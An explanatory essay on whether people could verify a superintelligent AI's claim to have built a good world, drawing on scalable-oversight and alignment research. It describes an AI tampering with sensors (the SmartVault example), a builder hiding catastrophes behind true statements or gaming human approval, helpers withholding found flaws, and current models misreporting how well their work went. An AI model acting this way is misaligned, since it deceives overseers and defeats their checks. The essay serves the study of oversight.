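# Verifying that a superintelligent AI has built a good world

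## What would have to be confirmed, and why is it hard?

Verifying the work of a superintelligent AI means deciding whether to believe a machine that can out-think everyone who might check it. A superintelligent AI, in the usual sense, is far better than the best human minds at practically every intellectual task. The problem is an extreme case of what AI researchers call scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes that field as the study of whether an overseer with limited resources can evaluate and steer a more capable system, and requires an oversight method to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the computation under review. Most work in the field concerns a single answer, proof or program, whereas here an AI claims to have brought about a good world, or to have a plan that will.

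The *builder* is the superintelligent AI, and the *checker* is the far weaker person or group that must accept or reject its claims. *Asymmetric computation* is the gap between what the builder can compute and what the checker can compute or examine.

A mild form of this problem already exists. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* gives one researcher's impressions, mostly from work with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. He had not seen the models lie in a clearly intentional way, but on very hard tasks their reports were often extremely misleading about how well the work had gone. Other AIs that reviewed the work could be surprisingly gullible. This is one person's experience with particular models, but it is enough to show that an AI can give a false report without intending to deceive, so even a well-meaning AI's work would need checking.

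### Ten billion lives and one year

Suppose a builder reports that ten billion people are now flourishing, and a thousand checkers have one year to accept or reject the report. If each checker works 2,000 hours, together they have 2 million hours, or 7.2 billion seconds. That is 0.72 seconds per person, about long enough to glance at a photograph.

If the checkers instead visited people for an hour each, they would meet 2 million of them, or one person in 5,000. To know a few lives properly, the whole team could watch in shifts and follow about 228 people through a single year, since a year of one life lasts 8,760 hours. Even if the team grew to a million checkers, they would have only twelve minutes per life.

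Reviewing the builder's decisions would take even longer than reviewing the lives. *Supervising AI Growth* (Davey, 2016) quotes the computer scientist Paul Christiano as saying that a good evaluation might take several hours for a decision that the machine made in one second. If each evaluation took three hours, 2 million hours would cover less than eight days of decisions by one machine making one per second.

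Christiano gave the example of a chess amateur who, given a few hours, comes to understand a stronger player's move. The amateur can do this because he knows the rules and can try the alternatives. *AGI Ruin*, a pessimistic essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), instead imagines showing people of the thirteenth century a correct design for an air conditioner. They would not see why the air comes out cold, and more hours with the design would not help them much, because it relies on physical regularities they have never heard of.

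### Four claims inside one report

"The world is good" is really four claims, and the evidence for one of them can be worthless for another.

1. The world is as the builder describes it.
2. Nothing terrible is hidden in it.
3. A world like that is good.
4. It will stay that way.

The description of the world consists of facts, such as how many people there are, how healthy they are, what they do all day, and what they would tell a visitor. Some of these facts are much harder to establish than others. Two people may seem equally cheerful during an hour with a visitor, one because her life is going well and the other because she is afraid to seem otherwise. Which of them is content is a fact, but the visitor can't tell from that hour alone.

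Whether something terrible is hidden is also a question of fact, with a value judgment inside it about what counts as terrible. For the worst cases that judgment is easy. If ten thousand people are suffering in a sealed facility under the sea, hardly anyone will argue over the word. The difficulty is that a builder can give a description in which every sentence is true and leave the facility out. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* separates honesty, a guarantee about the particular claim under assessment, from the safety of the whole interaction, and its discussion of earlier work notes that language models can use evidence to shift people's beliefs without relying on directly false statements. So a checker could confirm the entire description and still be badly wrong about the world. (A builder might also design its defects to pass inspection, which makes matters worse.)

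Whether the world is good is a value judgment, so checkers could disagree about it even if they had a complete and accurate account of the world. If it showed that the builder had removed the human capacity for grief, one checker might call this a mercy and another a mutilation. Another year of visits would not bring them closer, because they would already agree on every fact.

The claim that the world will stay good is a forecast. It is a factual claim, but it concerns whether the things that made the world good will last, so any mistake about what is good carries over into it. It also needs a time span, since "for a century" and "for as long as there are people" require very different evidence. If the world stays good only while the AI that built it keeps running it, the forecast becomes a claim about the AI. Checking what the AI produced then overlaps with checking how it came to produce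 it, or what it will do next. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* calls these two approaches output-focused and process-focused verification, and treats much of the alignment problem as coping with changes in how far people can rely on checking outputs.

### Before delivery and after it

The builder might ask for a verdict on a plan, or on a world that already exists. These are different jobs.

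When the checkers are judging a plan, they have only a prediction of its results, and the builder probably made that prediction. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a small version of this problem. An AI runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. A learned model predicts what the camera will show next, given its observations so far and a possible sequence of actions. People judge the predicted footage, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage they will like. Many of the action sequences are too complicated for anybody to follow. Some keep the diamond safe, but others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, and their predicted footage looks just as good.

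Christiano and colleagues think that adding more cameras, perhaps cameras that watch one another, is a sensible precaution, but they would not rely on it. A sophisticated enough plan may get around all the sensors, and they consider it dangerous and unstable to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from one's own security system. They also point out that the predicting model must in some sense contain the missing fact, since it could not otherwise have predicted what a tampered camera would show. The people judging the footage have no reliable way to get that fact out of the model.

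MIRI is more skeptical that people can check an AI's plans. An AI's output acts on the world through a huge domain that people only partly understand, so they cannot tell from reading the output whether the consequences will be good. MIRI argues that if people could fully understand the effects of an AI's actions in advance, the AI would have to be weaker than they are in that domain. This seems right about full understanding, but it may not rule out verification, because people accept many things they do not fully understand based on evidence that is easier to check. Whether such evidence could exist for a world is a separate question.

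Checkers can inspect a delivered world directly, but the builder controlled it first. The checkers read health statistics from clinics the builder set up and travel in vehicles it drives. MIRI's essay describes a similar problem with training an AI on human approval, where the AI can get a high score by doing well or by deceiving, corrupting or replacing the people who give the scores. In the ten-billion case, the builder could change the checkers without any sinister intent. If they grew up in its world and went to its schools, they will judge that world by standards they learned there.

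Verification is also hard because any check that needs the finished world comes too late to inform the decision to build it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), a preprint, makes a similar point about certifying an AI that changes over time. Some checks can take place only after the AI has changed, so they cannot inform the decision to allow the change. By then, the altered system is already acting without a certificate.

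### What cheap evidence would look like

The checkers would like to have something like a solved sudoku. A sudoku is a nine-by-nine grid with some digits already printed, and the solver fills in the rest so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Finding the solution may take an hour, but checking it takes a few minutes, because it only requires comparing the printed digits and going through the nine rows, columns and boxes. The filled grid is a *witness*, which means evidence that makes a true claim easy to check. Here the claim is that the puzzle has a solution. The check doesn't depend on who produced the grid, how they produced it, or whether they are trustworthy.

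A good way of checking is both complete and sound. *Completeness* means that it accepts a true claim, honestly defended, with high probability. *Soundness* means that it rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever the builder does. Carefully checking a Sudoku solution's printed digits and all 27 rows, columns and boxes is both complete and sound. Skipping the columns and boxes is complete but not sound, since every correct grid still passes but so do many wrong ones. Rejecting every grid without looking is sound but useless, because it rejects the correct grids too.

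*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) quantifies the two properties for a person reviewing an AI's claim. A review is (δ, γ)-certified if it accepts a false claim with probability at most δ and accepts a true claim from an honest AI with probability at least 1 − γ. The guarantee against false claims has to hold for every strategy the AI might use. The guarantee for true claims assumes an honest AI, because no procedure can make up for an AI that refuses to defend a true claim properly.

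Complexity theory, the part of computer science that sorts questions by the resources needed to answer them, has names for kinds of question that differ in how cheaply an answer can be checked. ("Short", "quick" and "modest" below all mean growing no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question.)

- NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short witness and a quick check. "Does this puzzle have a solution?", asked of grids of any size, belongs here.
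- Co-NP is the mirror image: every "no" has a short witness. Ask "Is this puzzle impossible?" and one filled grid refutes it, but nobody knows a short witness that would work for every puzzle that really is impossible, and most researchers doubt that there is one.
- PSPACE contains every question that a computer could settle with a modest amount of memory, however long it took. A typical example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length, where a winning plan needs an answer to every reply, then to every reply after that.

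Nobody has written the four claims down as mathematical questions, so the comparison is loose, but it helps show where the difficulty lies. "Somebody in this world is living well" resembles a question in NP, because producing one such person confirms it. "Nobody in this world is being tortured" resembles a question in co-NP, because one victim refutes it, while finding contented people, however many, does not quite establish it. "It will stay good" resembles the board game, because the world needs a response to every shock, including the shocks that follow each response.

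"This world is good" does not fit any class on the list, because these classes sort questions that already have a definite answer in every instance. Zhang and colleagues restrict their model in the same way, admitting only statements with a decidable truth value. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper on checking a single powerful AI, assumes that the checker has a description of the computation but is too weak to run it. It lists as an open problem the case in which the checker lacks even the description. Goodness looks like that case, because the checkers are short of computing power and also have no written procedure that would give the verdict if they had more.

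### Accepting a bad world, rejecting a good one

Checkers can accept a bad world or reject a good one, and guarding against one error tends to make the other more likely. Zhang and colleagues note that each additional check protects against false claims but also gives a true claim one more chance to fail. Suppose a world really is good, and each check has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly recording a fault. If these errors are independent and a single recorded fault means rejection, the world passes 1,000 checks only about 37% of the time.

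How strict to be depends on what the errors cost. Let *p* be the probability that the world is bad, *A* the cost of accepting a bad one, and *R* the cost of rejecting a good one. On a plain expected-cost reckoning the checkers should accept only if

$$pA < (1-p)R, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < \frac{R}{A+R}.$$

If wrongly accepting the world is 99 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the people judging it can tolerate a 1% chance that it is bad. If wrongly accepting it is a million times as bad, they can tolerate a chance of only about one in a million, and a year of visits seems unlikely to make them that confident.

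Two philosophical treatments of AI risk differ sharply on how large these losses are. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a family in a taxi at a lifting bridge. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Of course they decline. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Counting only the interests of people who already exist, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Both are writing about whether and when to develop advanced AI, but the same disagreement arises when someone has to check an AI's plan. *R* is five minutes in the taxi but a life in the surgery, and a checker who rejects a good plan that would have cured fatal diseases leaves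 people to die of them.

Bostrom's result depends heavily on whose interests it counts. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that it leaves out other important factors, including the impersonal perspective of minimising existential risk. This omission is large for a world that is supposed to last, because most of the people who would suffer if that world were wrongly accepted may not have been born yet.

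The consequences of a wrong verdict also depend on whether the checkers are judging a plan or a world that already exists. If they reject a good plan, they can review it again the next year, but that will be too late for anyone who has died in the meantime. If they accept a bad plan, it goes ahead. Rejecting a good world that already exists could upend the lives of ten billion people who were doing well. Accepting a bad one gives up any remaining chance of repair, though rejecting it might not change anything either if the builder already controls everything the checkers would need to repair it.

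## Is checking a world easier than building one?

Some AI researchers expect people to be able to check work they could never do themselves, because checking usually takes less effort than doing. If this is true of worlds, the checkers don't have to be as capable as the AI that built the world, as long as they can recognise whether it is good.

### The optimistic case

Jan Leike, who has worked on AI alignment at OpenAI and then Anthropic, argued in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) that evaluating work is generally easier than generating it. His main example was a computer program too large for people to check reliably for bugs. If a second AI points to a line and gives an input that makes it misbehave, a programmer can check that specific bug. Leike saw the same pattern in sport, where spectators can tell who is winning without being able to play that well, and in shopping, where people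 choose between smartphones they could not build.

He made the same claim about alignment research, both in that talk and in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. If good ideas in the field were no easier to evaluate than to think of, someone who had one could not convince anybody else, and everyone else would have to think of it themselves. The argument is reasonable, but it concerns ideas that one person can explain to another.

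Leike also gave some exceptions. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than working out whether a scribble is your signature. Later in the talk he wondered whether anybody has a good way to tell which economic policies are good. Checking a world is much more like checking an economic policy than checking a smartphone.

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives more examples on both sides. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to code, but a layperson can quickly check whether it works. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

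The website example also shows that the difficulty of checking depends heavily on what the person is checking for. A layperson can see that her photographs upload, but not whether the site is leaking her password.

Wei points out that preparation can make checking easier. Anybody can mark a mathematics competition with an answer key, and a programmer with a good set of tests can check code without reading it. But somebody has to produce the key or the tests first, and nobody has an answer key for judging whether a world is good.

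### A program that halts

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks the optimistic intuition that checking is easier than solving comes from a biased selection of problems. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he traces it to people who have spent a lot of time on P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most researchers expect the answer to be no, which makes checking look easier than solving. But NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Wentworth argues that the theory therefore supports only the much weaker claim that checking is easier than solving among problems where checking is easy.

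His counterexample is about computer programs, which either halt or run forever. Writing a program that halts is trivial, such as one that prints "hello" and stops. But no method can decide, for every program, whether it halts. The proof, which goes back to Alan Turing, starts by supposing that such a method, H, exists. We could then write a program D that applies H to D's own text and does the opposite, running forever if H outputs "halts" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong about D in both cases, so H cannot exist.

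Several commenters thought this proved less than it seemed to. Turing's result only rules out a single method that can tell, for every program, whether it halts. Some programs are still easy to check. For example, anyone can read a program with no loops, and no parts that call themselves, and confirm that it halts.

One commenter offered semiprimes as a better example. A semiprime is the product of two prime numbers, such as 8,633, which is 89 × 97. Making one takes a single multiplication. Someone who has only the number 8,633 must search for a divisor, and the first 23 primes all fail. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) explains that the search is practically impossible when the two primes have a thousand digits each. Checking a proposed pair of factors still takes a split second, so the difficulty of checking a semiprime depends on whether its maker hands over the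 factors.

In *Automation and Validation*, Cook calls this kind of evidence a certificate, and it serves the same purpose as the witness for a sudoku. He contrasts it with consistency checks, which are necessary but not sufficient, such as checking that a transaction's inputs equal its outputs. The checkers of a world could confirm that births minus deaths match the change in population. This might catch a careless builder, but a deceptive one would make the figures add up.

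Another commenter noted that in the halting example, whoever wrote the program gave no reason to believe that it halts. A checker could demand a proof and send back any program whose proof was too hard to follow. So how easy a world is to check would depend largely on what evidence the builder could provide.

### Asking for a taller pile

The main reply under Wentworth's post appears to be Paul Christiano's. He thinks most people get the intuition that checking is easier from everyday experience rather than from complexity theory. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and people can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it. These examples matter for AI because they are situations where people delegate work.

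Christiano then compares the halting problem to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. The maker can simply pile the sand twelve inches high. A checker who receives a pile 6.0000001 inches tall would need very precise instruments, and perhaps a more exact definition of "tall", to tell whether it qualifies. But she doesn't have to decide, because she can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and halts only if it finds one. The checker can reject that program and ask for another without working out whether it halts.

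This seems right about sand, and it is a good rule for any checker who can accept rejecting good work whenever it is hard to judge. That matters little if the next pile is obviously tall enough. But if every possible world of ten billion people is hard to judge, she will reject all of them, including the good ones.

A commenter defending Wentworth's post replied that adversaries are as much of a problem as borderline cases. An adversary looks for something that will fool the checker, and a fooled checker doesn't think the case is unclear. In a later discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a commenter distinguished work that a reviewer is unsure about from work that she wrongly trusts. She can send back the work she is unsure about, so the danger is the work she wrongly trusts. The commenter expected a good reviewer to make such mistakes rarely. That may be true of colleagues'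 code, but a superintelligent builder would know much better than a colleague what reviewers find convincing.

The two sides also disagreed about how reliable a check has to be. The post's defender argued that reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that on those terms nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. That standard works well for a contractor who wants to be hired again, but less well for a builder that has to get away with something only once.

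Christiano agreed that confirming that arbitrary software is secure is much harder than writing secure software. He attributed this almost entirely to the attacker's advantage, since an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to cover every point where an attack could come. But he argued that the same principle applies again, since it's hard to tell whether code has a security hole and quite easy to confirm a correct report of one. He asked for an example of a hole that people could not confirm even after someone had explained it.

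The post's defender said that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence. Christiano answered that difficulty comes in degrees, so people can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm. He added that if someone claims to have found a security hole and nobody can follow their reasoning, they can prove it by breaking into the system. He had looked at some results from the Underhanded C contest, whose entrants write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone had pointed them out.

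The history of the four-colour theorem provides evidence for both sides. The theorem holds that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood showed in 1890 that it was wrong. Once Heawood had pointed out the flaw, others could confirm it. But experts had missed it for eleven years, even though they had the entire proof and nobody was trying to deceive them.

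### One catastrophe, or none

Worlds differ from security holes in what the checkers need to know at the end. Let *C(x)* mean that something terrible is happening at place *x*. A report of a catastrophe and an assurance that there is none then look like this:

$$\exists x\; C(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall x\; \neg C(x).$$

The formula on the left means "there is some place where something terrible is happening", and the place is the witness. If somebody gives the checkers the coordinates of a sealed facility under the sea, they can send a submarine to look. They don't need to understand how the builder runs the world or trust whoever gave them the coordinates.

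The formula on the right means "at every place, nothing terrible is happening". This is the co-NP kind of claim, which no number of harmless examples confirms. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made a similar point about software when he said that testing can be very effective at revealing bugs but can never show that there are none. Luu quotes his remark in *Testing v. informal reasoning* while disputing a popular use of it.

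The same difference applies to plans. A commenter on Wentworth's post gave the example of confirming that a plan contains no secretly encoded message that would end the world. Having the plan in hand doesn't make this easy, even when there is no such message.

Sometimes it is easy to verify that nothing is wrong. A reader can see that a program has no loops and no parts that call themselves, which means it can't run forever. Another commenter noted that many websites don't accept HTML, the code behind web pages, from strangers because it is hard to verify that it's harmless. They accept only a simpler format that leaves less room for harm. Engineers often restrict what people can make in this way to avoid having to check whatever they make.

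The checkers could try this with a world, and it may be the best use of "make it taller". They might tell the builder to leave no sealed spaces and to keep a public record of what every machine does. A hidden prison would then break the rules by being hidden. But the checkers can't read a whole planet the way they can read a program's text. To know that the builder had followed the rule, they would have to confirm that no sealed spaces exist *anywhere*, which is another claim about every place.

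### What a helper's silence proves

The checkers could use a second AI to search for flaws. Suppose it finds forty catastrophes, the checkers confirm each one, the builder repairs them all, and the second AI then finds nothing more. The checkers now know that forty catastrophes existed and, if they inspected the repairs, that those forty are gone. A commenter on Wentworth's post asked what this loop of finding and fixing does to show that everything is now fine. If the builder repairs only the flaws that the second AI reports, any flaws it did not report will remain.

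Whether silence counts as evidence depends on how likely the helper was to speak up. Let *q* be the probability of a hidden catastrophe before the search, and *d* the probability that the helper would report one if it were there. If the checkers can dismiss every false alarm, then after the helper stays silent the probability of a catastrophe is

$$\frac{q(1-d)}{q(1-d)+(1-q)}.$$

Suppose the checkers initially estimate a 10% chance of catastrophe. If a helper that would report nine catastrophes out of ten finds nothing to report, their estimate falls to about 1.1%. If the helper would never report a catastrophe, their estimate stays at 10%, however long it searches. If wrongly accepting the world would be so bad that the checkers can tolerate only a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the helper can miss no more than about nine catastrophes in a million.

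Silence is therefore good evidence only if the helper would almost certainly find a catastrophe *and* report it. Leike came close to stating the first of these conditions. He described a process in which people evaluate easy tasks alone, then use an AI trained on those tasks to help them evaluate harder ones, and so on. At the second step, he said, evaluation is still easier than generation if the assistant is perfect at finding the bugs. He also warned that it soon becomes hard to know when to trust an assistant, because the assistant will be doing tasks that people can't evaluate directly.

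The checkers could test the helper by planting flaws and counting how many it finds. Leike proposed a similar test for AI answers, in which a subtle flaw is added to a real answer and people look for it with and without an assistant. But to be reasonably confident that the helper misses fewer than nine flaws in a million, the checkers would have to plant about 330,000, and the helper would have to find them all. The planted flaws would also have to resemble the ones a superintelligent builder would hide. Leike suggested having an AI as strong as the assistant plant the flaws, but this helps only if the builder is no stronger than that AI.

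Getting the helper to report what it finds is a separate problem. If the checkers reward it for each confirmed catastrophe, it has a reason to look and nothing to gain by inventing one. But they can't penalise it for hiding a catastrophe if they don't know it found one. Debate, where one AI gains by exposing the other's errors, is meant to give the helper a reason to report.

### Not knowing what to look for

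Wentworth later gave a different argument, which doesn't need an adversary or any theory of computation. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he looks around his house at a keyboard, a water bottle, a carpet and a refrigerator. He believes that if he picked one at random and researched it in depth, he would usually find a flaw that he hadn't noticed, that made his life worse and that would have been worth paying to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to have the same trouble, because they don't know what they want or what to pay attention to.

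A commenter had the opposite experience with popular products, mostly finding clever ideas in them that he would never have thought of. He added that buyers have limited time to choose, so it's fine if a huge research effort could have found something better. Both of them offer only impressions of what research into household goods would find.

Even if Wentworth is right about his house, building a better refrigerator would still be much harder for him than finding out what is wrong with the one he has. Checking can be far easier than building and still be too hard. Suppose that building a world took the equivalent of a thousand trillion hours of human work, and checking it took ten billion. Checking would then be 100,000 times easier than building, but a thousand checkers, who together work 2 million hours a year, would need 5,000 years to finish.

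### Outputs powerful enough to save the world

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the most sweeping claim against checking in his MIRI essay *AGI Ruin*. He argues that no output of an advanced AI is both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check before they use it. Paul Christiano replied that this is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In his experience, verifying is much easier than generating in almost every field of research and development. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea, and testing whether a quantum computer works by running experiments on it is much easier than building one.

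Some readers asked whether checking would still be easier than building if the builder were trying to fool the checkers. One answer was that someone trying their hardest to make computer chips that people will *think* are useful will usually end up making useful chips, because a convincing fake is harder to make than the real thing. This is plausible for chips, since a chip that passes every test its buyers can think of is probably good, but it is much less plausible for a world. If the checkers can visit only one person in 5,000, and the builder can predict or steer whom they visit, it can pass by giving only one person in 5,000 a good life.

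Yudkowsky's claim still goes further than his argument supports. A single output that is powerful enough and comes with evidence people can check would refute it. But Christiano's list of fields doesn't contain such an output. His examples come from fields where people already know roughly what a good result looks like and can try again if they get it wrong.

More recently, Leike has put much less weight on people's ability to check a superintelligence. In his essay *Alignment is not solved*, he is optimistic about alignment overall, but notes that current methods depend on people reading and understanding what the models produce. Once people can't understand the models' actions on many tasks, many of these methods won't work the same way. His team had also spent much of a year researching hard tasks without clear-cut answers and made little progress. He hopes instead that people can build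 an AI about as good as they are at alignment research, check *its* work, and leave the problem of superintelligence to it.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, also concentrates on AIs at the level of top human experts, and for much of his argument assumes that they are not scheming against people. Even then, he thinks some research is much easier to evaluate than the rest. He is most optimistic about research that experiments or formal methods can settle, and more worried about conceptual work, which people evaluate mainly by thinking about it. Judging whether a world is good looks more like conceptual work than like an experiment.

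### How far each argument goes

The optimists' case that checking is easier is strongest for the claim that the world matches the builder's description. If the builder reports a hospital where there is only a field, someone can point out the error and the checkers can visit to confirm it. This works less well for facts that a visit doesn't settle, such as whether a person who seems cheerful is frightened.

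Christiano's argument applies to hidden catastrophes that somebody reports, while Wentworth's applies to those that nobody reports. The checkers need to know about both kinds. They could take a lack of reports as evidence that there were no hidden catastrophes only if they had good reason to trust a helper to report any that existed.

Wentworth's refrigerator example is relevant to judging whether a world is good. A comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* imagines an AI that gives a buyer a mathematical proof that a particular refrigerator is the best one for him, according to his own long-term values. He can't check the proof, because he doesn't understand those values well enough to tell whether it makes the right assumptions about them. Another commenter replied that choosing a refrigerator isn't a computational problem at all. Nobody has written down a procedure for choosing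 the best refrigerator, or for deciding whether a world is good. Leike's smartphone buyer doesn't need one, because he only has to decide which phone he prefers. The checkers could also say which world they prefer, but this would not settle whether that world is good. To settle that, they would first need to write down what a good world is, which is a separate problem.

The claim that the world will *stay* good is most like Wei's diet, which takes a moment to propose and years to test. A helper might correctly warn that the world will collapse in eighty years, but the checkers can't inspect the world eighty years from now. Unless the cause is already visible, they have only the helper's argument and must decide whether to believe it.

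## Could someone inspect the result and approve it?

Before a builder carries out its plan, someone could look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) considered giving this job to one person, whom he called the Last Judge. The essay describes an AI that would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, had thought for longer and were closer to the people they wish they were, and then act on the answer. Yudkowsky worried that the programmers might do their best and still get the method wrong. So before they irrevocably started the AI, they might ask a tolerant, broad-minded person to look at the future it was about to create and answer yes or no.

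### One look and one bit

Yudkowsky wanted to limit the judge's influence to one bit of information, a yes or a no. If she likes everything about the predicted future except its schools, she can't ask for better schools. She can only accept the whole future or stop it. If the programmers could send the outcome back with corrections, they would be imposing their own wishes on everyone else, which he considered a way of taking over the world. He thought a no would leave humanity no worse off than before, but that leaves out anyone a good plan would have saved.

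A judge who can reject more than one outcome has some influence over the result, though. If the programmers change the AI after each rejection and show her a new outcome, she is choosing from a list. A choice among *n* options carries log₂ *n* bits, so three tries give her about 1.6 bits of influence and sixteen give her 4. Yudkowsky would allow about three tries. He thought that a team whose first attempt failed should rethink its whole strategy, and that a team needing more than three was incompetent.

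Extra tries also make the check less reliable. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the same proposal, warns that if a team took a dozen tries, the attempt that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. Suppose a team produces only bad designs, and the judge wrongly approves a bad design one time in twenty. The chance that she approves one is 14% after three tries and 46% after twelve. Each rejection is also evidence that the team doesn't know how to produce a good design, so she should be more suspicious of the twelfth design than of the first.

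### A good future that looks horrifying

Yudkowsky was at least as worried that the judge would reject a good future. He asks what Americans in 1800 would have thought of America in 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but he expects most of them would recoil from interracial marriage and perhaps wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. Other people would be horrified that federal law had imposed the change on every state. He thinks a future much better than the present is guaranteed to contain something that horrifies people today, because morality will have improved in ways they don't yet understand.

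In one of Yudkowsky's examples of what a judge might face, the AI takes individual freedom very seriously and applies it to babies. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult human, so the AI lets babies develop into something else. The judge sees weeping parents and reads learned moral philosophy explaining why this is right. Yudkowsky didn't expect this to happen, but he admitted that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would get some of them wrong.

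The comparison with 1800 assumes that the country improved. People can also be horrified because things have got worse, so the programmers may learn very little from a judge's horror. Suppose she would recoil from 90% of good futures and 99% of bad ones, and that good and bad futures are equally likely before she looks. If she recoils, the chance that the future is bad rises only from 50% to 52%. Her approval is stronger evidence, since it raises the chance that the future is good to 91%. But she approves only one good future in ten, and the 91% figure assumes that nobody has designed the bad futures to please her.

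Someone could explain the future to the inspector before she judges it. A patient guide might persuade some visitors from 1800 that interracial marriage is fine. But if only the AI that built the future understands it, that AI is the obvious guide, and a superintelligent AI could probably make a terrible future sound reasonable too.

Refusing to look is also dangerous. Arbital describes a hypothetical in which ancient Greeks build a superintelligence to carry out humanity's considered wishes. They may be horrified to see that the result has no glorious deaths in combat, and override it. But if they refuse to look on principle, an error in their method may turn their world into paperclips. Arbital calls this a trade-off between safety and moral hazard, the temptation to take control. It adds that looking may be dangerous in itself, because a predicted future could contain things that manipulate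 whoever sees them.

Arbital suggests a compromise in which one person looks and nobody else learns anything from a rejected future. The volunteer might sit in a room with explosives that go off if she says no. This would stop her from describing what she saw, but it would also give her a strong reason to say yes.

Yudkowsky didn't decide whether to use a Last Judge. His general rule was to trust nothing until you have seen that it works better than you do. He would want the AI to be significantly better than its programmers at checking whether an AI like it works sensibly, and he hoped a theory of safe AI would settle whether anyone also needed to inspect the result. But if the AI has to be better than the programmers at this checking, they are already relying on their confidence in the AI as well as on the judge.

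### Ratification

Nick Bostrom discusses a similar check in *Superintelligence* called ratification, in which people review what an AI intends to do before it acts. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of part of the book, distinguishes a genie, which carries out a command and then waits for another, from a sovereign, which pursues its aims without waiting for commands. Either might have a preview function that describes what it will do. Alternatively, people could ask an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, what the sovereign would do.

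Bostrom thinks the review might prevent an existential catastrophe, but it might also show a project's sponsors that they would get less than they hoped, which would make them less willing to let the AI serve everybody. Greedy sponsors seem like a much smaller problem than extinction. Leaving some things to chance might also reduce the sponsors' temptation to favor themselves. If a lottery held after the review decided who got which part of the future, they could see the whole plan without learning how they would do under it.

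It's harder to make sure that the description mentions what matters. Suppose the AI has never understood that people value being able to grieve. Its preview may cover health, work and friendship in great detail without mentioning that nobody grieves any more. To warn the reviewers, it would have to understand human values well enough to point out where it might have gone wrong, but not well enough to have got them right. An AI may pass through that stage, but probably not for long. The review also takes a lot of human time. A team of programmers could review one AI for a few weeks before letting it act, but nobody could keep reviewing trillions of AIs that were faster and smarter than people.

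### Whether a judge can make up for a bad goal

*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* argues that adding a judge to stop a bad launch doesn't make it less urgent to work out what the AI should aim at. Yudkowsky's judge was an ordinary person, but the judge in this paper is an *extrapolated* person, a mind that a computer derives from somebody by a procedure such as adding knowledge and time to think.

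Some of its arguments are simple. The off switch might not work, or reckless people who were sure they had the right goal might remove it. Careful people might also disable it if it kept stopping the launch and they decided it was probably faulty, especially if they feared a rival was about to launch something much worse.

The essay also describes a case where the switch works perfectly. The programmers want the judge to be an extrapolated version of a man called Steve, but their procedure rests on a false assumption about what a human mind is, so the mind it produces isn't Steve's. This mind understands what has happened and is uncomfortable with the goal. But because it doesn't come from a human, it is also very uncomfortable about blocking anything that humans have started, so it approves the launch. Steve doesn't object either, because he can't see what is wrong with the goal. If he could,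 he wouldn't have joined the project. The AI has no reason to object to its own goal.

The example is contrived, but the problem is general. If the same people choose both the goal and the judge, one mistake can spoil both. Yudkowsky's Last Judge has this problem to some extent, since a team that sees nothing wrong with maximising pleasure will probably appoint a judge who agrees. But an ordinary judge looks at the outcome, whereas the team may only have thought about the goal. Someone who found no fault with "make people happy" could still recoil from ten billion people lying sedated in bed. Inspecting the outcome can therefore reveal a bad goal, as long as the problem is visible.

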